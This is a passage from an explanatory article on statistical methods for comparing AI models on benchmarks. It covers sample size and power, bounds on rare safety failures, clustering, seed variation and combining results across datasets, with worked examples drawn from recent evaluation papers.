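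Evaluators can check a sample-size calculator against a known case. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 78% with an unpaired test at 80% power takes about 6,500 questions per model. A calculator that gives about 3,250 has left out the variance of one of the two models.

Ignoring the correlation causes the opposite error, making the running example seem to need 6,500 questions when 2,900 are enough. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library for comparing models. The library's standard power formula treats the two sets of scores as unpaired, so evaluators with paired data should instead use its simulation option, which allows for shared difficulty.

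### Why power can't rescue a finished result

After a nonsignificant result, researchers sometimes calculate the test's power by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call the use of such calculations to interpret results "fundamentally flawed". The flaw is that observed power is just the p-value in another form. It is very nearly the probability that a standard normal variable falls below |z| − 1.96, where z is the test statistic, which also determines p.

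| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 80% |
| 0.021 | 64% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.12 | 34% |
| 0.50 | 10% |

*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* points out that a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to observed power of exactly 50%. Every non-significant result therefore has observed power below 50%, whether the benchmark had 50 questions or 50,000, so researchers can always use observed power to blame a non-significant result on an underpowered test.

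Using observed power to argue for equality is worse, because higher observed power corresponds to a smaller p-value. A non-significant result with 45% observed power is therefore stronger evidence against the null hypothesis than one with 10%, though someone might mistake it for better evidence of no effect.

AI papers still report observed power. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "achieved power" above 99% for a pooled difference of 12.8 points with z = 5.72. A result that far from zero always has high observed power, so the figure adds no information. The paper also calculates that, with 200 responses per group, the test had 80% power for effects of at least 0.28 on Cohen's h, a standardised scale for differences between proportions. This second calculation is useful because it depends only on the design.

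Kotawala's resolution ratio also uses the observed gap, and Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio adds no information beyond the p-value. Its proper use is to help plan how long the next benchmark should be, and it can't show whether a ranking is true.

The same caution applies to comparing an observed effect with the minimum detectable effect. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of drift in language models' stored memories, found that one processing step changed a score by 0.009 over 172 items. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, so the paper treats the null result as inconclusive and estimates that detecting a 0.009 effect would take 10 to 15 times as many items. The result is inconclusive, but the 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033 already shows that. It also gives the range of effects compatible with the data, which a power calculation doesn't.

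### Rare failures and the rule of three

Safety evaluations often end with no failures. The usual standard error is then no help, but a direct calculation still gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

1. Let p be the true failure rate. A single trial is free of failures with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials are all free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Find the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
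3. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.
4. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as a one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The exact equation requires 299 trials without a failure to exclude a rate of 1%, and 2,995 to exclude 0.1%.

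The bound loosens quickly with each failure. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, an evaluation designed to tolerate one failure needs 473 trials, and one designed to tolerate two needs 628.

The rule comes from medicine, where trials of a new drug may show no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. It applies to slices of a safety benchmark in the same way. If a model gives no harmful responses to 600 prompts, 30 in each of 20 languages, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.5% overall but 9.5% for any single language. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the 3/n approximation to samples above 30 and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. For example, if a judge catches only 80% of harmful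 responses, 299 clean verdicts rule out a true rate of 1.25% rather than 1%.

A low rate of harmful outputs across prompts can also hide risk on a particular prompt. Most evaluations sample one or a few responses per prompt, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some prompts produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. Plain sampling would need about 30,000 responses with no harmful output to lower the bound for one such prompt to 1 in 10,000. The paper's proposed method needs far fewer samples because it steers the model towards harmful outputs and then corrects the estimate for the steering.

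### Separating two low failure rates

Comparing two models takes many more prompts than bounding one. Suppose that A fails on 0.5% of prompts and B on 1%, and that their failures are unrelated. The variances are 0.005 × 0.995 and 0.01 × 0.99, which add up to 0.014875, and the effect is 0.005. The requirement is

N = 7.85 × 0.014875 / 0.005² ≈ 4,670 prompts per model

At that size the evaluator would expect about 23 failures from A and 47 from B. With 1,000 prompts, the expected counts are 5 and 10, and power is about 25%.

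Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed only if their failures overlap. If B also fails half of the prompts that A fails, the share of prompts that exactly one model fails falls from about 1.5% to 1%, and the number needed falls to about 3,100.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, responses fell below a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases under the policy that the benchmark treats as correct, and in 1 of 72 under the plain model. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.116, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 15.7 points. *PresenceBench* doesn't claim that the policy makes responses less safe, and presents the imbalance as a hypothesis for further work. The interval includes an increase of 15 points, so it doesn't establish that the policy is safe. If the observed rates were the true ones, about 147 cases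 per group would give 80% power.

### An audit of eight safety suites

In July 2026, Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applied both kinds of calculation to eight published safety suites. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour to find weaknesses. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a company that sells security testing, so an independent check is worthwhile. Checking is also easy, because the calculations use only the number of prompts from each suite, and the failure rates are assumed.

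Kaur simulated a comparison between a model that fails on 1% of prompts and an improved one that fails on 0.5%. The simulation used a one-sided test, which has more power than the usual two-sided test because it tests for a difference in only one direction. The table shows Kaur's figures alongside a recalculation for a two-sided test, as well as what a run with no failures would establish.

| Suite | Prompts | Power, one-sided (Kaur) | Power, two-sided | Upper bound after no failures | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 0.1% |
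|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 10% | 1.2% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 13% | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 15% | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 47% | 0.14% | 12% |

The normal formula reproduces Kaur's one-sided figures to within two percentage points. It also gives Kaur's sample sizes for 80% power, which are 3,679 prompts per model for a one-sided test and 4,670 for a two-sided one. None of the eight suites is that large.

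Kaur nevertheless argues that safety benchmarks are not worthless. AdvBench has little chance of detecting an improvement from 1% to 0.5%, but a run on it with no failures excludes a rate of 1%. That takes at least 299 prompts, which seven of the eight suites have. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely from a model with a 0.5% failure rate as from one with a 1% rate, so it is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, so the same result is very weak evidence.

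Kaur argues that larger benchmarks are the wrong way to test for very rare harms. Below a rate of about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response would not double the odds in favour of a model with half that rate. A skilled attacker may provide stronger evidence. If a campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single unsuccessful campaign would shift the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. Those percentages are illustrative, and estimating the real ones requires testing the procedure on a model known to be unsafe. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the attacker writes, because each attempt builds on the last.

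The audit's table puts the benchmarks on one scale, which Kaur admits is a simplification. XSTest uses safe prompts to test whether models refuse too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so a "harm rate" of 1% means little for either. The calculations also treat the two models' results as unpaired, which understates power if the models fail on the same prompts. They treat all prompts as independent, which overstates power if many are variations on a template. A run with no failures bounds the failure rate only on similar prompts. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other more than three times as closely as they resemble a sample of 9,089 ordinary user queries. No large public collection of real attacks exists, so the prompts can't be compared with actual misuse in the same way.

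### Slices that can only be described

Dividing people into groups raises the minimum detectable effect, just as dividing questions does. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared language models' answers to a workplace survey with those of 263 Lithuanian employees, 76% of whom were women. With about 200 women and 63 men, the smaller group contributes most of the standard error. The minimum detectable difference between women and men is about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for an even split. Across all the demographic contrasts in the study, the median minimum detectable difference was 0.45, and 81% of the contrasts were underpowered for effects below 0.3.

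Some slices are too small for any useful statistical test. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, September 2026) describes a planned benchmark for translation from English into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two written forms of a language cluster spoken in Namibia and Angola. It will have 600 items, including a blind set of 180 that developers promise not to look at while building their systems. Tags mark eleven difficulties, such as negation, idioms and polite forms of address. Most tags will have 30 items, about nine of them in the blind set.

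The main score, chrF++, measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference in its characters and words. Küpers expects that gaps below about 3 points will often be indistinguishable from noise on the 180 blind items. The standard error for a slice of nine items is about 4.5 (√20) times as large, so the equivalent threshold is about 13 points. That figure is optimistic because the normal curve is unreliable with nine items. If reviewers instead marked each translation right or wrong, two systems that disagreed on 15% of items would disagree on one or two in a slice, and an exact test can't reach significance with fewer than six disagreements.

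The plan is inconsistent about these slices. Küpers calls nine items "a working minimum for slice-level comparison" but also describes the slice scores as interpretive and promises to print them with confidence intervals and a warning about slice size. The more cautious description is right. Nine items are enough to report that a system dropped the negation in six of them and to print those six translations, which could help a developer find the fault. They can't show that one system handles negation better than another unless the gap is enormous. Using all 30 items, as the plan allows for diagnosis, would lower the required gap only to about 7 points, and developers may already have tuned their systems on 21 of them. A slice would need about 180 blind items of its own to match the precision of the headline score.

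## How many independent sub-samples make a detection credible

The sample-size formulas use the number of independent questions, which is often smaller than the total number of questions in a benchmark. A model that misreads a passage may get all ten questions about it wrong, so the ten results contain little more information than one. The relevant sample size is the number of independent sub-samples, and what counts as one depends on the claim.

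| Claim | Independent unit | What adds no new units |
|---|---|---|
| Model A answers questions like these better than model B | A question, or a passage if several questions share it | More answers to the same question |
| Training method A produces better models than method B | A training run | More questions put to the same trained model |
| A's lead holds across languages in general | A language | More questions in the same languages |
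| A's lead holds across benchmarks in general | A dataset | More questions from the same datasets |

One evaluation can provide very different numbers of independent units for different claims. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions because it poses each of 250 problems in ten languages. It provides 250 independent units for a claim about new problems in those languages, but only ten for a claim about other languages.

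### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, for groups of related questions. Comparing two models this way takes four steps.

1. Take the question-by-question differences from the paired test and subtract the average gap.
2. Add up the results within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

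If the results within a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative values largely cancel in step 2, but if they are positively correlated, the totals and the standard error are larger. With one question per cluster, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

For planning, a shorter formula gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

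Here m is the number of questions per cluster. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) is the correlation between the results of two questions from the same cluster. It is 0 if knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 if all the results in a cluster are the same.

Suppose the 2,000 questions in the running example consist of 200 passages with ten questions each, and the ICC of the differences is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the benchmark provides about as much information as 1,050 independent questions. The standard error of A's 2-point lead rises from 0.86 to 1.19 points, and the p-value rises from 0.021 to 0.093. Detecting a 2-point effect with 80% power now requires about 5,600 questions instead of 2,900.

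Miller measured the inflation on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and their questions are clustered by passage. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the inflation.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Inflation | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
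| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

Miller concluded that the confidence intervals in Meta's report on Llama 3 were probably too narrow for reading comprehension. Those intervals are for one model's score. The difference between two models' scores usually clusters less, because subtraction cancels shared difficulty.

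Evaluators can also fit a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much scores vary between clusters and between questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fitted this kind of regression to the scores of six small language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. When the regression included a term for subject but not for question, the standard error of the gap between two language models was 1.57 points. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired test, because the regression then accounted for the language models having answered the same questions.

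However, neither version allows the gap between two models to vary by subject. Each subject's effect is the same for all six models, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. To match Miller's clustered formula for differences, the regression would also need a term for each combination of model and subject. Mandujano Reyes also found that the software can set the cluster variance to zero when clustering is weak, which hides the clustering. Calculating Miller's formula directly avoids this problem.

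### Fourteen subjects on MMLU-Pro

Treating MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters raised Kotawala's count of unresolved neighbouring pairs from four of nine to six. The median intraclass correlation was only 0.001, but because the clusters averaged 859 questions each, even that gives a design effect of 1.88. The z values in the table are calculated from Kotawala's published counts.

| | Fourth against fifth | Fifth against sixth |
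|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 6.61 points | 1.88 points |
| ICC | 0.036 | 0.0067 |
| Design effect | 31.5 | 6.7 |
| Questions needed if independent | 432 | 5,786 |
| Questions needed with clusters | 13,621 | 39,009 |
| z if independent | 14.6 | 4.0 |
| z with clusters | 2.6 | 1.6 |

After clustering, the 6.61-point gap is still significant but is smaller than the 2.80 standard errors needed to count as resolved. The 1.88-point gap is no longer significant. In both cases, a few subjects account for much of the difference between the models.

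The benchmark has 12,032 questions, and the roughly 1,600 more needed to reach 13,621 would have to come from new subjects, about two of the present size. Adding questions to the same 14 subjects makes the clusters larger, which raises the design effect. With an ICC of 0.036, 14 subjects can never be equivalent to more than 14/0.036, or about 390, independent questions, however many questions the benchmark has, and this pair needs 432.

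Whether subjects should count as clusters depends on the claim. If the claim covers only new questions from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, the subjects are fixed, so differences between them add no sampling error and the count of four unresolved pairs stands. The count of six applies if the claim extends to subjects outside the benchmark. Kotawala presents the second count as a sensitivity analysis and tried other groupings too. Random groups gave four unresolved pairs, splitting each subject in half gave five, and four groups based on difficulty gave all nine. The difficulty groups are hard to defend as clusters, because Kotawala formed them from the models' own results and any new version of the benchmark would also contain easy and hard questions.

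### More answers to the same questions

Repeated answers are the cheapest way to enlarge a dataset, but they use up a budget that could pay for new questions. For a claim about similar questions, the earlier formula gives the average a variance of (Q + A/R)/n, where Q is the question variance, A the answer variance, n the number of questions and R the number of answers to each. If the evaluator can afford B answers in total, then n = B/R, and the variance becomes

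(R × Q + A) / B

This is lowest when R is 1. Every further repetition adds Q/B to the variance, because it takes the place of a new question.

In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, so Q is 1/12 and A is 1/6. The table applies these values to a budget of 2,000 answers, with one unlimited case for comparison.

| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error of the score |
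|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.12 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.29 |
| 500 | 4 | 1.58 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.24 |
| 200 | Unlimited | 2.04 |

Even unlimited answers to 200 questions are less informative than one answer to each of 2,000. The same algebra holds for the difference between two models. Wang found that answer noise is often the larger part of that difference, which makes repeating questions more useful when no new ones are available. Repetition is still no better than collecting the same number of answers to new questions.

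*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on MMLU. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using all the available questions before varying the prompt wording. Evaluators can also choose which questions to repeat. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for dividing 1,100 outputs between new programming tasks and repeated runs. The method's confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

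Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation between repeated answers to the same question, but it doesn't make the score more precise. In Miller's example, the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer before the change. For multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability that the model gives to the right answer. This removes the variance between repeated answers without changing the temperature and, in the example, cuts the total variance by two thirds.

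A small spread between reruns is therefore weak evidence of precision. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, ran one model three times at temperature zero and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks it measured. It warns against using these deviations to compare models, because every run used the same questions.

Evaluations of agents can have more than two levels. In *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a system searches for evidence and answers from it. One dataset has 96 questions, two searches per question and five readings of each set of evidence. That makes 960 readings but only 96 independent units, so the bootstrap resamples whole questions, each with all its searches and readings.

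### Training runs

Two training runs with the same method and data produce different models if their random seeds differ. The seed typically sets the starting values of some weights and the order of the training data. If developers train one model with method A and another with method B, a test on a million questions can show which model is better, but it can't separate the effect of the method from random variation between runs.

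Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek and compared several datasets and training schedules on a 1,000-question test. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Every accuracy effect they had measured was smaller than the 7.7-point range, and the check overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated that the variation between runs was about twice the test's sampling error.

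With that standard deviation, detecting the largest reported effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per configuration, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. A 2-point effect would need about 76, even at the usual 80% power. These numbers are very rough because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the 6.3-point effect could require anywhere from 3 runs to about 400. The low-scoring model also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so the spread may reflect an occasional training failure more than consistent variation between runs.

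One accuracy effect was still significant, a 6.9-point difference associated with a second phase of training (p = 0.0008 across 15 independently trained models). This difference is also smaller than the range between the three seeds, but averaging over many runs reduces the noise. Although accuracy varied between seeds, the main behavioural result didn't depend on the seed, because models from all three reasoned in Greek almost without exception.

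Other recent studies report seed variation from negligible to large:

- In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a small language model. Over three training seeds, most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one was 6.9. On coding, the final models from Claude Code averaged 70.5% and those from Codex 63.9%. With three runs each, that 6.6-point gap is only 1.6 standard errors.
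- *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 points for one training method over three seeds and 1.6 points for another over four, on the same test.
- *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) retrained a model of Latin three times and calls the variation comparable to that from sampling test sentences. It compares standard deviations with the half-widths of 95% intervals, however, and a half-width is about two standard errors. For its main retrieval score, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.9 points and the sampling standard error about 1.5, a ratio of about two, as in the Greek study.

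A developer therefore can't use a seed standard deviation measured on another method or task. Rerunning only part of training also underestimates the standard deviation. *Feeling of Knowing* varied the seed only in its last training stage, with every run starting from the same point, and notes that this leaves out variation from the earlier stages.

Retraining a large model several times is often too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints of a single run as a guide to the noise instead. Those checkpoints don't count as independent runs, because they share their starting weights and nearly all their training data, but their variation can help show that a gap is too small to trust.

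### The smallest number that can reach significance

The simplest test across sub-samples uses only the direction of the effect in each one. This sign test is the coin-toss calculation of the exact test, with sub-samples in place of discordant pairs. The first can go either way, and each of the other k − 1 has an even chance of agreeing with it, so the two-sided p-value when all k agree is

p = 2^(1 − k)

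A t-test also uses the size of the effects. It divides the average effect by its standard error, as the paired test does, but has a higher threshold when there are few sub-samples, because a standard deviation estimated from a few values is unreliable.

| Sub-samples | Sign test p-value if all agree | t threshold at the 0.05 level | Average effect needed, in standard deviations between sub-samples |
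|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.30 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 3.18 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 2.57 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 2.26 | 0.72 |

The sign test requires at least six sub-samples to reach significance, and all six must show an effect in the same direction. If one sub-sample goes the other way, the minimum rises to nine. The t-test can reach significance with three, but only if the effect is large and very consistent. It also assumes that effects across sub-samples roughly follow a bell curve, and three or four values are too few to check that.

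*VectraYX-Nano* (2026) compared versions of a small Spanish cybersecurity model over four seeds, and the versions ranked in the same order on one benchmark with every seed. For any two versions, four agreements out of four give p = 0.125, which is encouraging but not significant.

If the runs of two methods aren't paired, an exact test counts the ways to divide the runs between the methods. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports the gap between the worst run of one kind of model and the best run of another, with three seeds for each. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the test gives p = 0.10, because two of the 20 ways to divide six runs into equal groups separate them completely. With four runs of each method, complete separation gives p = 0.029.

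These numbers show when significance becomes possible. The number needed for good power can be far larger, as it was for the Greek models.

### Few or uneven clusters

Clustered standard errors produce more false positives when there are few clusters, for two reasons. First, the formula measures each cluster's deviation from an average calculated from the same clusters. Each cluster pulls this average towards itself, which makes its deviation look smaller. With equally sized clusters and no correction, the standard error is about 11% too small for five clusters and 2.5% too small for 20. Second, the standard error varies more from sample to sample when there are few clusters, and a test based on the normal distribution does not account for this variation.

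*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, says there is "no magic number" of clusters that is enough, contrary to the common rule of 50. The usual method is fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but can fail with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. Most of the difference comes from how uneven the clusters are. In one simulation with 201 clusters, one of which held half of the data, the false positive rate approached 50% instead of the intended 5%. Adding very small clusters does no harm but helps little, so 5 large clusters and 15 tiny ones should be counted as about 5 clusters.

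The guide recommends several corrections:

- Use the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. For the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.16. On its own, the guide warns, this is often not enough.
- Calculate a jackknife standard error, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how far the estimate moves. For G clusters, its square is (G − 1)/G times the sum of the squared changes.
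- Run a wild cluster restricted bootstrap almost every time, at least as a check. For a simple average of paired differences, this means assuming that there is no effect, flipping the signs of whole clusters at random and counting how often the t statistic is as large as the observed one.

The bootstrap can't produce a p-value below the sign test's minimum. Five clusters have only 32 possible patterns of signs, so even when all five agree, the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.063.

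Evaluators may also have to choose which level to cluster by, such as passages or the subjects that contain them. Clusters that are too narrow miss real correlation, which causes false positives that become more common as the dataset grows. Broader clusters can reduce power, and there may be too few of them for the formula to work. The more cautious of the guide's two rules of thumb is to use the level that gives the largest standard error.

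The guide also advises against clustering at a finer level than the level at which researchers assign a treatment. Developers comparing training methods assign each method to a whole run, so all the answers from one trained model belong to one cluster. The guide adds that when only one cluster receives the treatment, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. This applies to a developer who compares ten baseline runs with a single run of a new method.

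Some data are clustered in two ways at once, as MGSM scores are by problem and by language. For a claim about new problems and new languages, the guide's two-way clustering method adds the variance clustered by problem to the variance clustered by language, then subtracts the unclustered variance, which would otherwise be counted twice. The result still depends on only ten languages.

### Effects carried by one sub-sample

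Sub-samples can all show an effect in the same direction even when almost all of it comes from one of them. Suppose A leads B by an average of 2 points across six languages, in one of two patterns.

| | Spread over all six | Concentrated in one |
|---|---|---|
| Leads, in points | 0.5, 1.2, 1.8, 2.2, 2.8, 3.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 10 |
| Sign test p-value | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| t-test p-value | 0.006 | 0.27 |
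| Average without the largest lead | 1.7 points | 0.4 points |

Unlike the sign test, a leave-one-out check can tell the two patterns apart, because it repeats the analysis without each sub-sample in turn. *Cluster-Robust Inference* suggests publishing all the estimates in a table or histogram. In the concentrated pattern, leaving out the sixth language lowers the average from 2 points to 0.4, so "A is 2 points better across languages" is a poor description of the data. Kotawala applied the check to the subjects in the MMLU-Pro result. Six pairs stayed unresolved in 11 of the 14 cases and five in the other three, so the increase from four unresolved pairs didn't depend on any single subject.

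When leaving out one sub-sample at a time, it is better to watch the estimate than its p-value, which tends to rise whenever there is less data. The leave-one-out results also don't count as separate confirmations. With ten sub-samples, any two of the reduced datasets share eight of their nine parts, so ten positive estimates come from nearly the same data.

Leaving out the sixth language shows that the average depends on it, but not whether the 10-point lead there is real. A held-out split can test that. The evaluator sets aside some questions in that language before looking at the results, or writes new ones, and measures the gap again on those questions. The lead should shrink towards zero if it came from a lucky draw of questions and persist if it is real. The test doesn't show whether the lead would extend to a seventh language. It also can't detect a lucky training run, because the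 same two trained models answer both sets.

The split has to keep each cluster within one half. If five questions about the same passage go into each half, a model that misreads the passage does badly in both, and the second half seems to confirm the first.

Splitting the test also reduces power. In the running example with independent questions, halving the test to 1,000 questions lowers the chance of detecting a true 2-point effect from 64% to 37%. An evaluator who required significance in both halves would detect the effect only 14% of the time.

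## Pooling several datasets and counting where the effect holds

Splitting a test into parts reduces statistical power, and combining several tests can restore it. Suppose A and B answer five benchmarks that have no questions in common, and A leads by 1 point on each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Each benchmark then has a z of 1/0.7 = 1.43 and a p-value of about 0.15, so the difference isn't significant on any single benchmark. But five small leads in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, and a pooled analysis tests them together.

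### Averaging the effects

The standard method averages the effects and gives precise estimates more weight.

1. Give each benchmark a weight of 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. A benchmark with a standard error of 0.7 gets four times the weight of one with 1.4.
2. Multiply each effect by its weight, add the results and divide by the sum of the weights. This is the pooled effect.
3. Divide 1 by the square root of the sum of the weights. This is the pooled standard error.

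These inverse-variance weights give the smallest possible standard error for an average of independent estimates. In the example the weights are equal, so the pooled effect is 1 point and its standard error is 0.7/√5, or 0.313. That gives z = 3.19 and p = 0.0014.

The calculation assumes that the five errors are independent. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, the design effect from the previous section applies, and the squared standard error becomes

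(0.7² / 5) × (1 + 4 × ρ)

A correlation of 0.3 raises the standard error to 0.46 points and p to about 0.03. The five benchmarks provide as much information as 2.3 independent ones. Each added benchmark helps less, because the standard error can't fall below 0.7 × √0.3, or 0.38 points.

Dror and colleagues treat two datasets as independent if they share no examples and neither is a transformation of the other, such as a translation. That rule suits a claim about two particular models but not one about two training methods, because one lucky training run can raise a model's scores on all five benchmarks. A judge that favours A on every benchmark is a worse problem, because pooling shrinks the standard error but not the judge's bias.

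### Combining p-values

An evaluator may have only p-values, or may have results on scales that don't average sensibly, such as accuracy on one benchmark and F1 on another. In either case, the evaluator can combine the p-values with Fisher's method or Stouffer's method. According to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), Fisher introduced his in the 1932 edition of a textbook, and Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues put theirs in a footnote to a 1949 study of soldiers.

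- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms. For k independent tests, −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₖ) follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if there is no effect anywhere.
- Stouffer's method turns each p-value back into a z, adds the z values and divides by √k. The result follows the standard normal distribution if there is no effect anywhere.

Stouffer's method also allows weights. If each z has a weight of 1/SE, the answer is identical to that of the inverse-variance average.

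Both methods need one-sided p-values, because a two-sided p-value doesn't show which model was ahead. On each of the five benchmarks, the one-sided p-value for a lead by A is 0.077, half the two-sided value. The table uses only one-sided p-values and compares this case with one in which a single benchmark provides all the evidence.

| p-values on the five benchmarks | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
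| 0.077 on all five | 0.004 | 0.0007 |
| 0.0001 on one, 0.5 on the other four | 0.008 | 0.048 |

Stouffer's method is better than Fisher's at detecting a small effect on every benchmark, but worse at detecting a large effect on only one. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) describes Stouffer's method as a compromise between methods that respond mainly to the smallest p-value and those that respond mainly to the largest. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) compares methods for drug approvals based on two trials and warns that Fisher's method targets the more extreme of the two true effects.

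The difference matters most when the effects conflict. Suppose A is 3 standard errors ahead on one benchmark and 3 behind on another. Stouffer's z is zero, so the two-sided p-value is 1. Fisher's method gives a one-sided p-value of 0.01 for a lead by A, and the same for a lead by B. *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited* (2009) shows geometrically that conflicting effects are almost never significant under Stouffer's test, but are significant under Fisher's whenever one of them is strong enough.

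For both methods, the null hypothesis is that there is no effect on any dataset, so rejecting it supports only the claim that there is an effect on at least one. An evaluator who uses two-sided p-values in Fisher's method also can't tell which model is better. In the running example, this mistake gives p = 0.043, and the p-value would be the same if B had led on two of the five benchmarks.

Both formulas also assume independent tests, but AI papers sometimes apply them without accounting for correlation. *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) applied Stouffer's method to every combination of dataset and metric and reported combined z values of 10 to 18. Several metrics computed from the same training runs are unlikely to be independent. If there were twelve such tests with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the combined z would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 instead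 of 1, and a reported 10 would shrink to about 3.9. The advantage would probably still be significant, but the evidence would no longer justify p-values as small as 10⁻²⁵.

*Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (2025) uses the harmonic mean of the p-values instead, a method designed for dependent tests. But the harmonic mean of five p-values of 0.15 is still 0.15, so this method treats five weak results that agree as no stronger evidence than one.

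### Effects that vary between benchmarks

The pooled p-value of 0.0014 supports a claim about the five benchmarks analyzed. It comes from a fixed-effect analysis, which counts only the error within each benchmark. A random-effects analysis treats the five as a sample from a larger population of benchmarks and estimates the average effect over that population. Its standard error also has to include the variation in true effects between benchmarks, because another five would have different true effects.

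If A led by exactly 1 point on every benchmark, the results would show no sign of such variation. Suppose instead that A's leads are −0.5, 0.2, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.6 points. They still average 1 point, and each still has a standard error of 0.7. The most common method, DerSimonian and Laird's, works as follows.

1. Measure how far the effects lie from the pooled effect, in standard errors, then square the distances and add them up. The sum, called Cochran's Q, is 12.1 here.
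2. Compare Q with the number of benchmarks minus one, which is its expected value when all the true effects are equal. Here 12.1 is far above 4, and p = 0.016.
3. Estimate τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. With equal standard errors, τ² is the variance of the observed effects minus SE². Here that is 1.485 − 0.49 = 0.995, so τ is about 1 point.
4. Add τ² to each squared standard error and recompute the weights. The pooled standard error becomes √((0.49 + 0.995)/5), or 0.545 points.

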